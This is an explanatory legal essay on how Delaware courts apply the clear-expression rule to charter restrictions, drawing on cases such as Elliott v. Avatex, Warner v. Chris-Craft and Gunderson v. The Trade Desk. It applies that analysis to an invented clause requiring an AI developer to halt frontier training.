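# How Delaware Courts Read Restrictive Charter Terms, and What This Means for an AI Training Halt

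## What is a corporate charter, and what would a training-halt clause ask a court to do?

A corporate charter is a corporation's founding document. Delaware, the US state where many large American companies incorporate, calls it the certificate of incorporation, and filing it with the state creates the corporation. The charter sets out the company's name, purpose and stock. It can also restrict what the company and its directors may do, and lawyers have long used such restrictions to protect investors. An AI developer could use one for a different purpose by including a training-halt clause, which requires the company to stop training AI models when a stated condition, called the trigger, occurs.

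Whether a training-halt clause would stop training depends on how a judge reads it. Under the clear-expression rule, Delaware judges expect a charter to state special stock rights and limits clearly, and will not presume them. The rule developed in disputes over investors' votes on mergers, which have little to do with AI.

### What the charter outranks

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, or DGCL, governs corporate charters. Section 102 sets out what a charter must contain and what it may contain. The charter must state a name, a registered office, a purpose, the authorized stock and the person who signs. The purpose can be as broad as "any lawful act or activity", subject to any express limits the drafters add. Under section 102(b)(1), a charter may also include any provision for managing the business, and any provision that creates, defines, limits or regulates the powers of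 the corporation, its directors or its stockholders, as long as it does not contradict state law. A training-halt clause would most naturally fall under section 102(b)(1).

A company's charter is subject to state law but overrides everything else the company writes for itself. Bylaws, the internal rules on matters such as meetings and officers, can cover almost any part of the business, but section 109(b) bars a bylaw that conflicts with the charter. Board resolutions and company policies rank below the bylaws.

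The published safety frameworks of AI developers belong in that bottom tier. A framework typically describes which dangerous abilities the company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Under corporate law, the framework is a policy, so the board, or the executives it delegates the subject to, can rewrite it without asking stockholders. However, other bodies of law may attach consequences to a broken public promise.

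A charter is harder to change. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the board must first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable, so stockholders cannot start the process themselves. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then vote in favor, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Finally, the company must file the amendment with the state. Name changes and some adjustments to share numbers have fewer requirements.

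How much protection this gives depends on who holds the votes. At The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company, the chief executive controlled about 49% of the voting power, as Vice Chancellor Fioravanti noted in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024). In a company like that, one person can almost decide a majority vote alone. Drafters can write a larger required vote into the charter, and under section 242(b)(4) only that same larger vote can remove the requirement.

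### Why a limit on the board belongs in the charter

Under Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, each corporation's board of directors manages its business and affairs, or directs their management, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. By default, then, the board decides which models to train, at what scale, and when to stop. Judges defer to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully, a practice that gives the State of Delaware's official guide, *The Delaware Way*, its title. A stockholder whose only complaint is that a training run is reckless therefore has little recourse in court.

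Delaware courts test directors' actions twice, once for legal authority and once for equity, as Fioravanti recalled in the Trade Desk case. The equity test is roughly whether the directors used their authority fairly. A charter limit such as a halt clause falls under the test of authority, so a court would ask whether the charter allowed further training. If it didn't, the directors couldn't defend their decision to continue by showing that they had weighed it carefully.

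Litigation over the investment bank Moelis & Company shows why it matters where a limit on the board is written. The company had signed an agreement requiring its board to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking eighteen categories of action. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) struck down much of the agreement, mainly because its limits were outside the charter. Under his ruling, internal arrangements outside the charter violate section 141(a) if they take away a significant part of the board's authority, but Moelis could have had most of what he wanted by putting it in the charter. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in January 2026. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) reports that the court did so on the ground of laches, which bars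 claims brought too late. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the justices classed the agreement as voidable rather than void because the company could have reached the same ends lawfully, for example by amending its charter. Both courts therefore treated the charter as a lawful place for limits of that kind.

Any clause with a trigger must also satisfy section 102(d). That section lets most charter terms depend on facts outside the charter, including "a determination or action by any person or body", if the charter sets out "clearly and explicitly" how those facts affect the term. A company could therefore tie a halt to a test result or an outside evaluator's finding. The legislature set this clarity requirement, and judges may add to it.

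### Shares, votes and public benefit

Common stock is the ordinary kind of share. It usually carries a vote and a claim on whatever remains after creditors and senior investors are paid. Preferred stock carries contractual rights that common stock lacks, such as priority in dividends, priority in payment if the company dissolves, or a veto over certain acts. The clear-expression rule relies on the wording of Section 151(a) of the Delaware Code, which requires the rights and restrictions of each class to be "stated and expressed" in the charter or in a board resolution that the charter authorizes.

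A protective provision is a charter term that forbids the company from taking a listed action without the consent of a named class of holders. Those holders give or refuse consent in a separate vote, called a class vote. In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (Veasey, 1998), the leading case on the clear-expression rule, the preferred stock had no vote on ordinary matters, but the company needed the consent of two-thirds of it to make certain changes to the charter.

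A class of stock can delay a merger even when its owner is missing. In 2006, World Focus decided to take full ownership of its subsidiary Aegis Communications Group, an outsourcing company, by merger. Aegis had 29,778 shares of Series B preferred stock outstanding, and the terms of the stock required the class's approval before any merger. The holder on the company's books had gone through liquidation, and nobody could find the present owner. As Justice Holland recounted in *Matulich v. Aegis Communications Group, Inc.* (2008), World Focus had to go to court and place notices in two European newspapers, and it completed the merger only after a judge deemed the silent holder to have consented.

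Some AI developers are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit corporations whose charters name a public benefit. Anthropic is a PBC with a special class of shares that elects directors, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires PBC directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

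The statute does not require a PBC to stop dangerous training just because it has a safety mission. Directors deciding whether to stop satisfy their duties if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The public's interest in the named benefit does not give directors a duty to members of the public. To sue to enforce the balancing duty, plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

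The first ruling on PBC directors' duties came only on July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed claims over a financing that would take two investors from about 25% of a company to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the decision as giving significant protection to boards that are informed and disinterested and act with a rational purpose. The dispute did not involve safety, but the same approach would give a board wide discretion to weigh a risk from its models against its revenue and continue training. A halt clause is meant to remove the board's discretion over whether to continue.

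### The courts and how they read

A dispute over a halt clause would very likely start in the Delaware Court of Chancery, since section 111 of the DGCL allows suits to interpret, apply or enforce a charter there. The court does not use juries. According to its *Judicial Officers* page, it has one Chancellor and six Vice Chancellors, whom the governor nominates and the state senate confirms for twelve-year terms. The Delaware Courts credit it with developing the state's case law on corporations. Appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court, whose rulings bind the Court of Chancery.

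Chancery is a court of equity, so it can order a company to do something or to stop. To get a permanent injunction, a plaintiff has to win on the merits, show that remedies such as money damages would be inadequate, and persuade the judge that the balance of the equities favors the order. The court can move fast. Stephen Gunderson, the stockholder in the Trade Desk case, sued on October 4, 2024 and lost on November 6, eight days before the vote he wanted to stop. The case moved that quickly in good part because both sides agreed that the question was purely one of law. A dispute over whether an AI model is dangerous would involve questions of fact and expert witnesses.

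Delaware judges read a charter by the rules they use for contracts. Under the objective theory, they give the text the meaning an objective, reasonable third party would take from it, even if a drafter privately intended something else. They read the document as a whole and try to give every term some effect, so they avoid readings that make part of it redundant, or "surplusage". Where the text is clear, they apply its plain meaning.

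Holland explained that contract language is ambiguous only if it is reasonably open to two or more meanings, and that a disagreement between the parties to a lawsuit is not enough to make it so.

That definition mattered in the dispute over the Aegis merger. Carlo Matulich, a former common stockholder unhappy with the price, argued that the Series B right of "approval and consent" was really a right to vote on the merger. If he was right, the parent company, World Focus, could not use a short-form merger, a quick procedure that spares the parent from having to prove that the terms were entirely fair to the minority. The procedure requires the parent to own at least 90% of every class that has a vote on the deal, and World Focus owned about 94.84% of the common stock but less than 90% of the Series B. The Supreme Court found no ambiguity, because one line of the stock's terms denied the holders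 any "voting rights" and another gave them approval and consent, so the drafters must have treated the two as different things. That distinction decided the case, though a lay reader might find it thin, since the holders would have expressed their consent by majority.

### The specimen clause

No company wrote the following clause. It is an invention, short and vague on purpose, to serve as a running example:

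> If the Corporation's models pose a catastrophic risk, the Corporation shall halt frontier training until adequate safeguards are in place.

"Frontier training" means, loosely, the training of models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. As English, the sentence gives no trouble. Suppose, though, that a stockholder believes the trigger has occurred, the company disagrees and goes on training, and the stockholder asks the Court of Chancery for an injunction. The judge would then need answers to questions such as these:

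- Which models are "the Corporation's models"? The phrase might or might not take in a model halfway through training, one that the company uses internally and never released, or one that a subsidiary owns.
- How probable and how large must the harm be to count as a "catastrophic risk"? Does a model "pose" that risk if a competitor's product already creates the same danger?
- Who determines that the trigger has occurred? Section 102(d) would let the charter name the board, an outside evaluator or anyone else, and the specimen clause names nobody. If the judge has to decide, on what evidence?
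- Does "frontier training" include further training of an existing model, or the small experiments that prepare a large run?
- How quickly must the company "halt"? A run might have three weeks left.
- What makes safeguards "adequate", in whose opinion, and may the company restart on its own say-so?
- Who can enforce the clause, given that it grants no class of stock a vote or a right of consent?
- Does the duty survive if the company merges into another corporation whose charter has no such term, or moves its training to an affiliate?

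A judge would also have to decide whether the clear-expression rule applies to the specimen clause at all. The rule developed in cases about preferred stock and the "stated and expressed" language of section 151(a). The specimen clause, by contrast, limits the corporation itself, as section 102(b)(1) allows, and gives no stockholder a dividend, a preference or a veto.

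## What is Delaware's clear-expression rule, and how did Elliott v. Avatex apply it?

Under Delaware's clear-expression rule, judges treat all of a corporation's shares as equal unless the charter makes them unequal. They will not infer a special right from the stock's name or from what most investors in that position would have wanted. The investors relying on special rights won in *Elliott v. Avatex*, the 1998 decision that the Delaware Supreme Court now quotes for the rule, although the rule has a reputation for defeating such investors.

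### From Gaskill to Waggoner

Justice Moore traced the rule's history in the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Waggoner v. Laster* (1990). One of the earliest cases he cited was *Gaskill v. Gladys Belle Oil Co.* (1929). The corporation statute allowed stock to have whatever preferences the charter stated or expressed, and the Court of Chancery reasoned that stock could therefore have no others, so the word "preferred" had no special meaning by itself. Strine (2013), in *Poor Pitiful or Potently Powerful Preferred?*, describes another 1929 case, in which a company called some of its shares preferred without describing any preference, and the court concluded that the word "meant nothing". In *Holland v. National Automotive Fibres* (1937), the Court of Chancery added that a charter is not clear enough if it states preferences in contradictory terms that cannot be reconciled.

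Preferred holders could still win under this rule. In *Ellingwood v. Wolf's Head Oil Refining Co.* (Richards, 1944), only the company's common stock normally had a vote. If the company fell two years behind on its preferred dividends, the preferred holders could take over the whole vote and keep it until the company had paid them a full year's dividend of 6%. They took over the vote in 1936. The company paid the full 6% in 1942, but by the 1943 annual meeting it still owed them more than six years' worth of dividends. The common holders argued that they had regained the vote and would keep it until a new two-year default built up.

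Judge Richards accepted that nothing is presumed in favor of preferences, but he read the charter as a whole and ruled that the preferred holders could take the vote again immediately. The charter gave them that option "if at any time" the company was two years in arrears, and described it as a continuing right. Two of the five judges dissented. Judge Terry started from the same presumption as Richards and reached the opposite conclusion, and Chief Justice Layton complained that the majority had made a simple thing complex. The rule did not decide the case for any of the judges, who disagreed about what the charter's words meant.

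The rule's modern wording comes from *Rothschild International Corp. v. Liggett Group* (1984), in which the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that "Stock preferences must also be clearly expressed and will not be presumed." Liggett's preferred holders had lost their shares in a merger. They argued that the merger was in effect a liquidation, which entitled them to the payment the charter promised if the company liquidated. The court rejected the claim (McEllin 2010, *Rethinking Jedwab*).

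Six years later, *Waggoner* tested how much authority a board could draw from a general charter phrase. Thomas Waggoner ran STAAR Surgical, which made soft lens implants for cataract patients. In 1987 the company was short of cash, its bank wanted personal guarantees for $3.5 million of debt, and Waggoner was the only director willing and able to provide them quickly. In return he wanted control of the company for as long as the guarantees lasted. The directors discussed the deal by telephone for about 25 minutes. Waggoner received 100 preferred shares whose terms let him elect a majority of the board. In August 1989 he used the shares to remove the other directors, who were about to remove him.

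STAAR's charter allowed the board to issue preferred stock and listed the terms it could set, including dividends, redemption prices and conversion rights, but not voting rights. Waggoner relied on a different sentence, which gave the common stock the exclusive vote except where the law or a board resolution provided otherwise, "as hereinafter set forth". He argued that an exception for board resolutions must mean that the board had the power to pass them.

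The argument was reasonable, but Moore rejected it. He held that the sentence was a general reservation clause, phrased in the negative and too vague to give the board a specific power. Its last words also seemed to refer to the list, which did not include voting rights. He acknowledged that the omission might have been an accident but refused to supply the missing words. Waggoner then asked the court to correct the charter to match what the stockholders had intended, but the evidence of their intent was equivocal. The company had taken his guarantees, but the votes were still void because the board had never had the power to create them, and the other directors' conduct could not make them valid.

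### Two clauses and two mergers

In both *Warner v. Chris-Craft* and *Avatex*, preferred stockholders could veto harmful changes to the charter, and the company planned a merger that would eliminate their shares. The courts had to decide whether the veto also covered the merger.

This was an open question because of the doctrine of independent legal significance. The DGCL often provides more than one route to the same result, and under this doctrine an act valid under one section does not have to meet the conditions of another. Section 242(b)(2) requires a class vote on a charter amendment that adversely changes the special rights of a class. Section 251, which governs mergers, requires only a majority of the stock entitled to vote and allows a merger to convert shares into cash or other securities. A company that wants to avoid the class vote can therefore set up a subsidiary and merge into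 it. Companies often do this, according to Cane, Choi and Gitterman (2011) in *Recent Developments Concerning Preferred Stockholder Rights under Delaware Law*.

In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989), Chancellor Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the holders of Warner's Series B preferred stock had no separate vote on a merger between Warner and a subsidiary of Time Incorporated. Time had already bought about half of Warner's common stock at $70 a share and planned to get the rest through the merger. The merger would also turn the 15.2 million Series B shares, held by a company that Chris-Craft Industries controlled, into a new series of Time preferred stock. Warner and Time conceded, for the sake of argument, that this exchange would hurt the holders.

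The clauses in the two cases compare as follows:

| | Warner's Series B | Avatex's First Series |
|---|---|---|
| Consent required | Two-thirds of the series | Two-thirds of the series |
| Acts covered | To "amend, alter or repeal" any charter or bylaw provision; under a parallel clause, to "alter or change" rights of the preferred stock | "Amendment, alteration or repeal" of any charter provision, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" |
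| Harm required | Adverse effect on the stock's rights or its holders | Material and adverse effect on the stock's rights or its holders |
| Separate merger clause | Yes, with a vote if other stock would rank ahead of theirs | None |
| Proposed merger | A Time subsidiary merges into Warner, and Warner survives | Avatex merges into its own subsidiary and disappears |
| What holders would receive | Senior preferred stock in Time | Common stock in the subsidiary |
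| Ruling | No class vote | Class vote |

Allen took the "amend, alter or repeal" clause first. The merger would lead to a charter amendment, because Warner would have to remove the Series B from its charter once the shares no longer existed. But that amendment was a formality that Warner could complete later. Section 251 would convert the shares whether or not Warner had amended the charter, so the holders would be just as badly off without the amendment. The harm therefore came from the share conversion, and the clause covered only harm from changes to the charter.

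The "alter or change" clause was harder, because it did not refer to the charter. Allen thought it unlikely that the drafters had mergers in mind. Their wording closely followed section 242(b)(2), and expert drafters would know that this section gives no class vote on a merger. The drafters had also dealt with mergers in a separate clause, which gave the Series B a vote only if the company issuing their new shares had other stock ranking ahead of those shares. Time's new preferred stock would rank first, so that clause did not apply. If "alter or change" covered every harmful merger, the drafters would have had no reason to write the merger clause.

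Allen admitted that his reading left the "alter or change" clause with almost no effect, except perhaps in an event such as a dissolution. Chris-Craft's reading would have made the merger clause redundant instead, so some redundancy was unavoidable. He mentioned the clear-expression rule but hardly needed it, since he did not see even a reasonable likelihood that the drafters meant to include mergers. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed without writing an opinion, and the Court of Chancery was still citing Allen's decision in April 2026.

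### Avatex, step by step

On April 13, 1998, Avatex Corporation created a subsidiary called Xetava. The next day it announced that it would merge into Xetava, which would then change its name to Avatex. The company admitted that Xetava existed only to carry out the merger and eliminate the rights of the First Series preferred stock. The preferred holders would receive about 73% of the new common stock and the old common holders about 27%. The plaintiffs, who included the investor Elliott Associates, said Avatex was so weak that all of its value lay in the preferred stock. If so, the merger would give more than a quarter of that value to the common holders.

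The Court of Chancery followed *Warner* and ruled for the company. It reasoned that the conversion into common stock would cause the harm, as in *Warner*. It read the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" as describing only ways of amending or repealing the charter, and nobody was proposing to amend Avatex's charter, which would disappear along with the company.

The plaintiffs gave the Supreme Court three reasons to distinguish *Warner* from their case. Veasey, writing for a court of five, relied on only one, that the Avatex clause had different words. The other two concerned the structure and business purpose of the mergers.

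To work out what the words meant, he looked to section 251, under which a merger or consolidation can affect a charter in three ways. The merger agreement can amend the surviving company's charter. It can leave one company's charter in force and end the legal effect of the other's. In a consolidation, the companies combine into a new corporation with a new charter, and the old charters lapse.

Avatex argued that the First Series could vote on a merger only if the company survived it and amended its charter in the process. But the provision also included the word "consolidation". No existing company survives a consolidation, so there is no surviving charter to amend, and Avatex's reading gave the word no effect. Veasey concluded that the drafters must have wanted a vote on at least some transactions in which Avatex and its charter would disappear. The Xetava merger was not a consolidation,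 but it would also make the company and its charter disappear.

Veasey still had to match the disappearance to one of the listed acts. Avatex had conceded that the merger would make its old charter a "legal nullity". "Repeal" fit because to repeal something is to nullify it, a meaning Veasey supported with a modern dictionary and an 1809 law dictionary. "Amendment" and "alteration" fit less well because the merger would not change the old charter's wording.

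The remaining issue, which had decided *Warner*, was what would cause the harm. Veasey held that the conversion of the shares and the repeal of the charter would both cause it. In *Warner*, he wrote, only the conversion had done so, because the clause lacked the phrase about mergers. The wording of a contract cannot change whether an event hurts someone, so his distinction makes more sense as an account of what the parties had agreed to count as a cause than as an account of cause and effect. The Avatex clause joined the merger and the charter change, which Warner's clause had treated as separate events, so under its terms holders who lost their charter protections through a merger were harmed by a repeal.

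The court reversed, and the First Series kept its veto. So in the leading case on the clear-expression rule, the court enforced the restriction against the company. Under the rule as Veasey stated it, any rights, preferences and limitations that distinguish preferred stock from common "must be expressly and clearly stated", and courts will not presume or imply them. He found that this charter met the standard and that no reasonable reading of it would deny the vote.

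Before the Delaware Supreme Court ruled, the Court of Chancery had read the same clause the other way. A federal court in California had done the same with a nearly identical clause in 1997, when it applied *Warner* in *Aaron v. Empresas La Moderna*. A right can evidently count as clearly expressed even if establishing it takes a close argument about one word and the structure of the merger statute. This helps anyone defending an imperfectly written restriction, although the First Series clause did contain the word "merger".

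The plaintiffs accepted that the First Series would have no veto over a merger that gave its holders the same security in a new company or paid them off in cash. The appeal concerned only the charter's text. Veasey did not address whether the Xetava merger was fair, or the plaintiffs' other claims for breach of fiduciary duty and of the implied covenant of good faith.

### The guide for drafters

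Veasey ended by telling future drafters what they would get for their words:

- **Amendment, alteration or repeal only:** the preferred holders have no class vote on a merger.
- **The same words plus "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise":** they have a class vote if the merger results in an amendment, alteration or repeal that harms them.
- **A vote on any merger, or on any merger that gives them junior stock:** they have a broader right than the First Series had.

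Avatex's charter contained an example of each. The Series A preferred stock had the basic version, so it had no vote on the Xetava merger. The First Series had the added phrase, and the Second Series, which had no shares outstanding, had a vote on almost any merger. The contrast with the Second Series also mattered to the argument, because it showed that nobody was claiming that the First Series could veto every merger.

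Using only part of the phrase is risky. In *Sullivan Money Management v. FLS Holdings* (1992), the preferred holders had a class vote on harmful changes to their stock's terms by charter amendment "or otherwise". FLS planned a merger that would pay them off in cash. The Court of Chancery held that "or otherwise" did not clearly and expressly include a merger, though an ordinary reader might well think it did, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 1993. In *Avatex*, Veasey said he did not need to interpret those two words, because the First Series clause also included "consolidation".

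A merger could eliminate a training-halt clause, just as it would have eliminated Avatex's charter. Suppose an AI developer's charter requires an 80% vote to amend the specimen clause but not to approve a merger. Under the reasoning in *Warner*, holders of a bare majority could approve a merger into a subsidiary whose charter has no halt clause. Opponents might still argue that the directors breached their fiduciary duties, but the 80% requirement would probably not help them.

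### Footnote 46 and "strict construction"

In *Waggoner*, Moore had described the rule more severely. He said that courts must "strictly construe" stock preferences because they depart from the common law, under which shares are equal. Any ambiguity would count against the preference.

In footnote 46 of *Avatex*, Veasey disapproved of "strict construction" as a name for how courts analyze stock preferences. He still approved of the result in *Waggoner* and kept the wording of *Rothschild* as the right statement of the rule. But lawyers often use the term, he noted, for statutes that depart from the common law and for certain contracts, such as forfeitures, penalties and restrictive covenants. He also thought it a problematic gloss on *Rothschild* because of other doctrines. He referred to *Kaiser Aluminum* (1996), in which the court had read hopelessly ambiguous text against the company that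 drafted it, whereas Moore's approach would have let the company benefit from its own bad drafting.

The choice between "strict construction" and the *Rothschild* wording can matter in a close case. A judge who construes a clause strictly may look for the narrowest meaning the words will bear. Avatex had such a reading, under which the clause gave a vote only on amendments to a surviving company's charter. Under the *Rothschild* wording, the judge reads the clause like any other contract term and, if it clearly grants the right, has no reason to narrow it. Veasey took this approach when he refused to ignore the word "consolidation".

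Some writers kept using the "strict construction" label after the footnote. Thirteen years later, Cane and colleagues discussed *Avatex* under the heading "Delaware's Strict Construction of Preference Rights". They added that commentators see the case as different from the others because the court considered what the drafters had intended. They also cited Dale Oesterle, a writer on merger law, who believed that the court was doing damage control to reassure people surprised by its strict readings of boilerplate. McEllin lists *Avatex* among decisions that construed terms strictly against preferred holders, which is hard to reconcile with the preferred holders' win.

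### Reasons for the rule

The simplest reason for the clear-expression rule is that section 151(a) requires special rights to be "stated and expressed." If the charter leaves those rights for the board to set, section 102(a)(4) requires an "express grant" of authority, which was missing in Waggoner. The statutory text is a good reason to look for a right only in the charter or an authorized resolution. It is a weaker reason to demand unusually clear wording, since a vaguely worded right is still written down.

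Predictability partly fills that gap. Companies reuse the same charter phrases, so a ruling on one company's charter affects the value of stock in many others. Veasey defended his three-way guide as uniform and predictable, and agreed that courts should avoid creating lasting uncertainty about boilerplate in financial documents. He was also struck by how much the crucial clauses in *Warner*, *Sullivan* and *Avatex* differed. He attributed the differences to drafters adapting standard terms, investors negotiating for protection, poor drafting, or some mix of these.

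The rule also protects common holders, because a preference usually comes at their expense. Money that goes to preferred holders first may never reach the common holders, and a veto can stop a sale that they want. Strine, who headed the Court of Chancery when he wrote his article, points out that a young company's common holders may include employees who accepted a risky job on the promise that the company would try to succeed. If judges could add to the investors' preferences after the fact, these employees would be harmed by a right that was not in the charter.

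Another argument for the rule is based on incentives. *A Theory of Preferred Stock* (Bratton and Wachter, 2013) discusses it as a "penalty default", a background rule that at least one side will dislike enough to write a better term. If judges refuse to protect preferred holders whose charter lacks merger protection, future investors should insist on including it. Bratton and Wachter accept the theory but doubt that it works as neatly in practice.

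### The dispute over harshness

Critics say the rule leaves preferred holders with too little. Much of their argument concerns a distinction that McEllin traces to *Jedwab v. MGM Grand Hotels* (1986). In that case, a merger would pay common holders $18 a share and preferred holders $14, and the preferred stock's terms did not cover mergers. The Court of Chancery held that the text governs the special rights of preferred stock, while directors' fiduciary duties also apply to rights that preferred holders share with common holders. The clear-expression rule applies to the special rights.

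McEllin argues that preferred holders are poorly protected. When their interests conflict with those of common holders, directors can favor the common holders, and courts will usually defer to the directors' judgment. When preferred holders rely on their special rights, she argues, courts read the terms too narrowly. Her examples include *HB Korenvaes v. Marriott* (1993), in which preferred holders objected to a spin-off that would give a large dividend to the common holders alone. Their terms dealt with some distributions to common holders, but by her account the court found that the terms did not specifically contemplate this one.

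She also doubts that the text reflects a real bargain, because the company often writes the terms before it offers the stock and nobody can foresee every transaction. Among other remedies, she proposes that courts read an implied covenant of good faith into the terms, so that directors could not deprive preferred holders of the benefits they expected. She draws on Lawrence Mitchell, who argued in 1996 that preferred holders resemble common holders more than they resemble creditors, because both own part of the company and have no guaranteed payment.

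Bratton and Wachter illustrate their argument with a buyer who will pay $140 million for a company whose preferred stock is worth $80 million and whose common stock is worth $20 million. The preferred holders have a right to $150 million in a liquidation, but their terms do not cover mergers. The board, which the common holders elect, could give the preferred holders $70 million, leaving them worse off after a profitable sale. A class vote would prevent this, but it would also let the preferred holders hold up the sale to demand a larger share.

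For that reason, Bratton and Wachter argue, companies have legitimate grounds to refuse a class vote, and the lack of one does not prove that investors agreed to accept whatever treatment they received. They examined 22 sets of terms for preferred stock registered for public offering since 2009 and found that half gave holders a class vote on mergers or other effective protection. Among privately placed issues from the second quarter of 2011, only 29% did. They want courts to remain able to review whether the board acted in good faith, with the burden of proof on the board.

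Strine replied that nobody has to buy preferred stock and that those who do are sophisticated. He cited a 2005 study of venture capital contracts, in which 81% required the preferred investors' approval for mergers and similar deals and 91% let them block harmful charter amendments. He suggested that when such a common term is absent, the parties may well have left it out on purpose. He also questioned how much the preferred holders' record in court proves, because companies may usually honor clear rights without a lawsuit. The cases that reach court would then come from holders who want something extra. He called these extras "noncontractual contractual" rights and saw no reliable way for a judge to value them.

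The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. Venture capital funds negotiate their terms, while public-offering buyers mostly have to accept what the company wrote. McEllin's complaint about one-sided drafting is therefore somewhat persuasive for public buyers but much less so for funds.

Bratton and Wachter mainly want protection where the charter provides none, so much of the dispute also goes beyond how to read a clause. Strine's argument is stronger when investors could have written the protection themselves, and in *Avatex* six added words were enough for a veto. But his argument, like the one from incentives, assumes that the people who need a term can bargain for it. Most of the people a training halt would protect own no stock in the company and have no part in writing its charter.

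## Does the rule cover limits on what a company or its board may do?

The clear-expression rule protects the default that all shares are equal. A training halt clause leaves the shares equal but limits the company, and therefore the directors, who would otherwise decide whether to keep training. A judge who required such a clause to be unusually clear would have to base that requirement on a different default.

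A court might read a training halt narrowly because it departs from one of two default rules in Delaware law, that a majority of votes decides and that the board runs the business. A company might also compare the halt to some private restrictions that courts already read narrowly, such as limits on the use of land. Or a judge might apply no presumption and read the halt like any other contract term. The choice of approach makes no difference if the clause has only one reasonable meaning, but it could decide the case if the clause has two.

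### Why charters rarely restrict the business

Judges have had few chances to answer the question because companies rarely write business policy into their charters, as Northwestern law professor Dhruv Aggarwal discusses in *Self-Binding Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Boeing's charter is seven pages long and Google's is eleven, and both allow any lawful activity. Boeing's has no policy responding to the company's recent accidents, and Google's has none on data privacy, even though privacy lawsuits have led to billions of dollars in judgments against the company.

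Aggarwal sees managers as the main obstacle, because they do not want to commit to policies that could expose them to lawsuits. He writes that if Google's charter promised specific privacy practices, its stockholders could sue over a broken promise, which they cannot do now. Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine lets stockholders sue directors who fail to oversee the company properly, but it requires only compliance with existing law, however weak.

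He argues that Delaware would not have to change its law to allow such terms. The DGCL's text permits them, and judges increasingly treat corporate documents as contracts and have upheld novel clauses. The Delaware Supreme Court's test, which Justice Valihura (2022) restated in *Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc.*, supports him. Under that test, a charter term may depart from the common law unless it conflicts with a statute or a settled public policy.

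Aggarwal expects large institutional investors to spread these terms by voting for them and pressing managers to accept them. He thinks companies can limit the risk of frivolous lawsuits by adopting only policies worth the cost of litigation. A training halt is hard to justify on that basis, because it would cost the company revenue and mostly protect outsiders.

### Majority rule and the 80% vote in *Centaur*

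The doctrine most similar to the clear-expression rule protects decision by majority vote. In *Standard Power & Light Corp. v. Investment Associates* (1947), the Delaware Supreme Court treated the election of directors by a majority of the votes cast as a foundation of corporate democracy. A charter or bylaw that altered this principle had to be "positive, explicit, clear and readily understandable". In *Centaur Partners, IV v. National Intergroup, Inc.* (1990), Justice Walsh applied that standard to a supermajority term, which requires more than a majority to approve an act.

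Centaur Partners and its allies owned 16.53% of National Intergroup, a drug wholesaler with metals businesses, and wanted it to sell all or much of its assets. Stockholders elected a third of National's nine directors each year, so Centaur could not win control at one meeting. It proposed a bylaw enlarging the board to fifteen, which would let Centaur elect eight directors, a majority, in 1990. National's charter required an 80% vote to change its article on the board "or any similar provision" in the bylaws. Centaur argued that this phrase was ambiguous and that the consent of 50.1% of the shares was enough to adopt the bylaw.

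Walsh's starting point favored Centaur. He described a supermajority term as effectively disenfranchising the majority, because it gives a minority a veto. He therefore required that there be "no doubt" that the stockholders had wanted the term. If it was ambiguous, majority rule would apply. This is close to the "strict construction" that Veasey later disapproved of for stock preferences, because every ambiguity counts against the restriction.

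Centaur still lost, because Walsh held that the charter article and the bylaw were similar. Both dealt with the size and election of the board, and both set an 80% requirement. Stockholders had approved both at the 1984 annual meeting, after reading a proxy statement that listed discouraging hostile takeovers as one purpose. As in *Avatex*, the court set a demanding standard and then enforced an imprecise phrase in full.

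The reason for requiring clarity in Walsh does not apply to the duty to stop training, because a halt takes no vote away from the majority. If the charter sets no higher threshold, the board can propose removing the halt and an ordinary majority can approve. The reason does apply to a term that makes the clause harder to amend, such as an 80% vote requirement, because a minority could then keep the halt in place against the wishes of everyone else. A drafter who wants both should expect a court to examine the amendment requirement more strictly than the halt.

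### The Trade Desk's move to Nevada

Even a clear supermajority term protects a charter only against the acts it covers. In September 2024, The Trade Desk's board proposed making the company a Nevada corporation by conversion, which section 266 of the DGCL allows without a merger. A conversion needs a majority of the outstanding voting power, and the chief executive alone held almost that much. But Article X of the charter required a two-thirds vote to "amend or repeal" any of five articles, or to "adopt any provision" inconsistent with them. Both sides in the lawsuit that followed agreed that the Nevada charter would be inconsistent with some of those articles.

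Gunderson argued that the conversion would in substance amend and repeal the protected articles. Fioravanti relied on *Warner* and *Avatex* to hold that a simple majority was enough. Gunderson objected that those cases concerned preferred stock, and Fioravanti answered that *Centaur* requires the same clarity from supermajority terms. He also cited *Starkman v. United Parcel Service* (1999), in which the Court of Chancery applied *Warner* and *Avatex* to a vote of all the stockholders together. The Court of Chancery has therefore already extended the requirement of clear wording beyond preferred stock.

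Fioravanti also relied on the wording of Article X. It began with the company's right to amend "this Restated Certificate", and the two-thirds requirement referred to the same document. Those words fit an amendment under section 242, not a conversion under section 266. Fioravanti reasoned that the Nevada charter would be a separate document, not a new version of the Delaware one. Elsewhere, the Trade Desk charter required class votes on some mergers and on "any other transaction" with a similar effect on stockholders, so its drafters knew how to cover more than amendments. Article X also applied despite any law that would permit a lesser vote, but Fioravanti held that this language did not extend the article to more kinds of acts.

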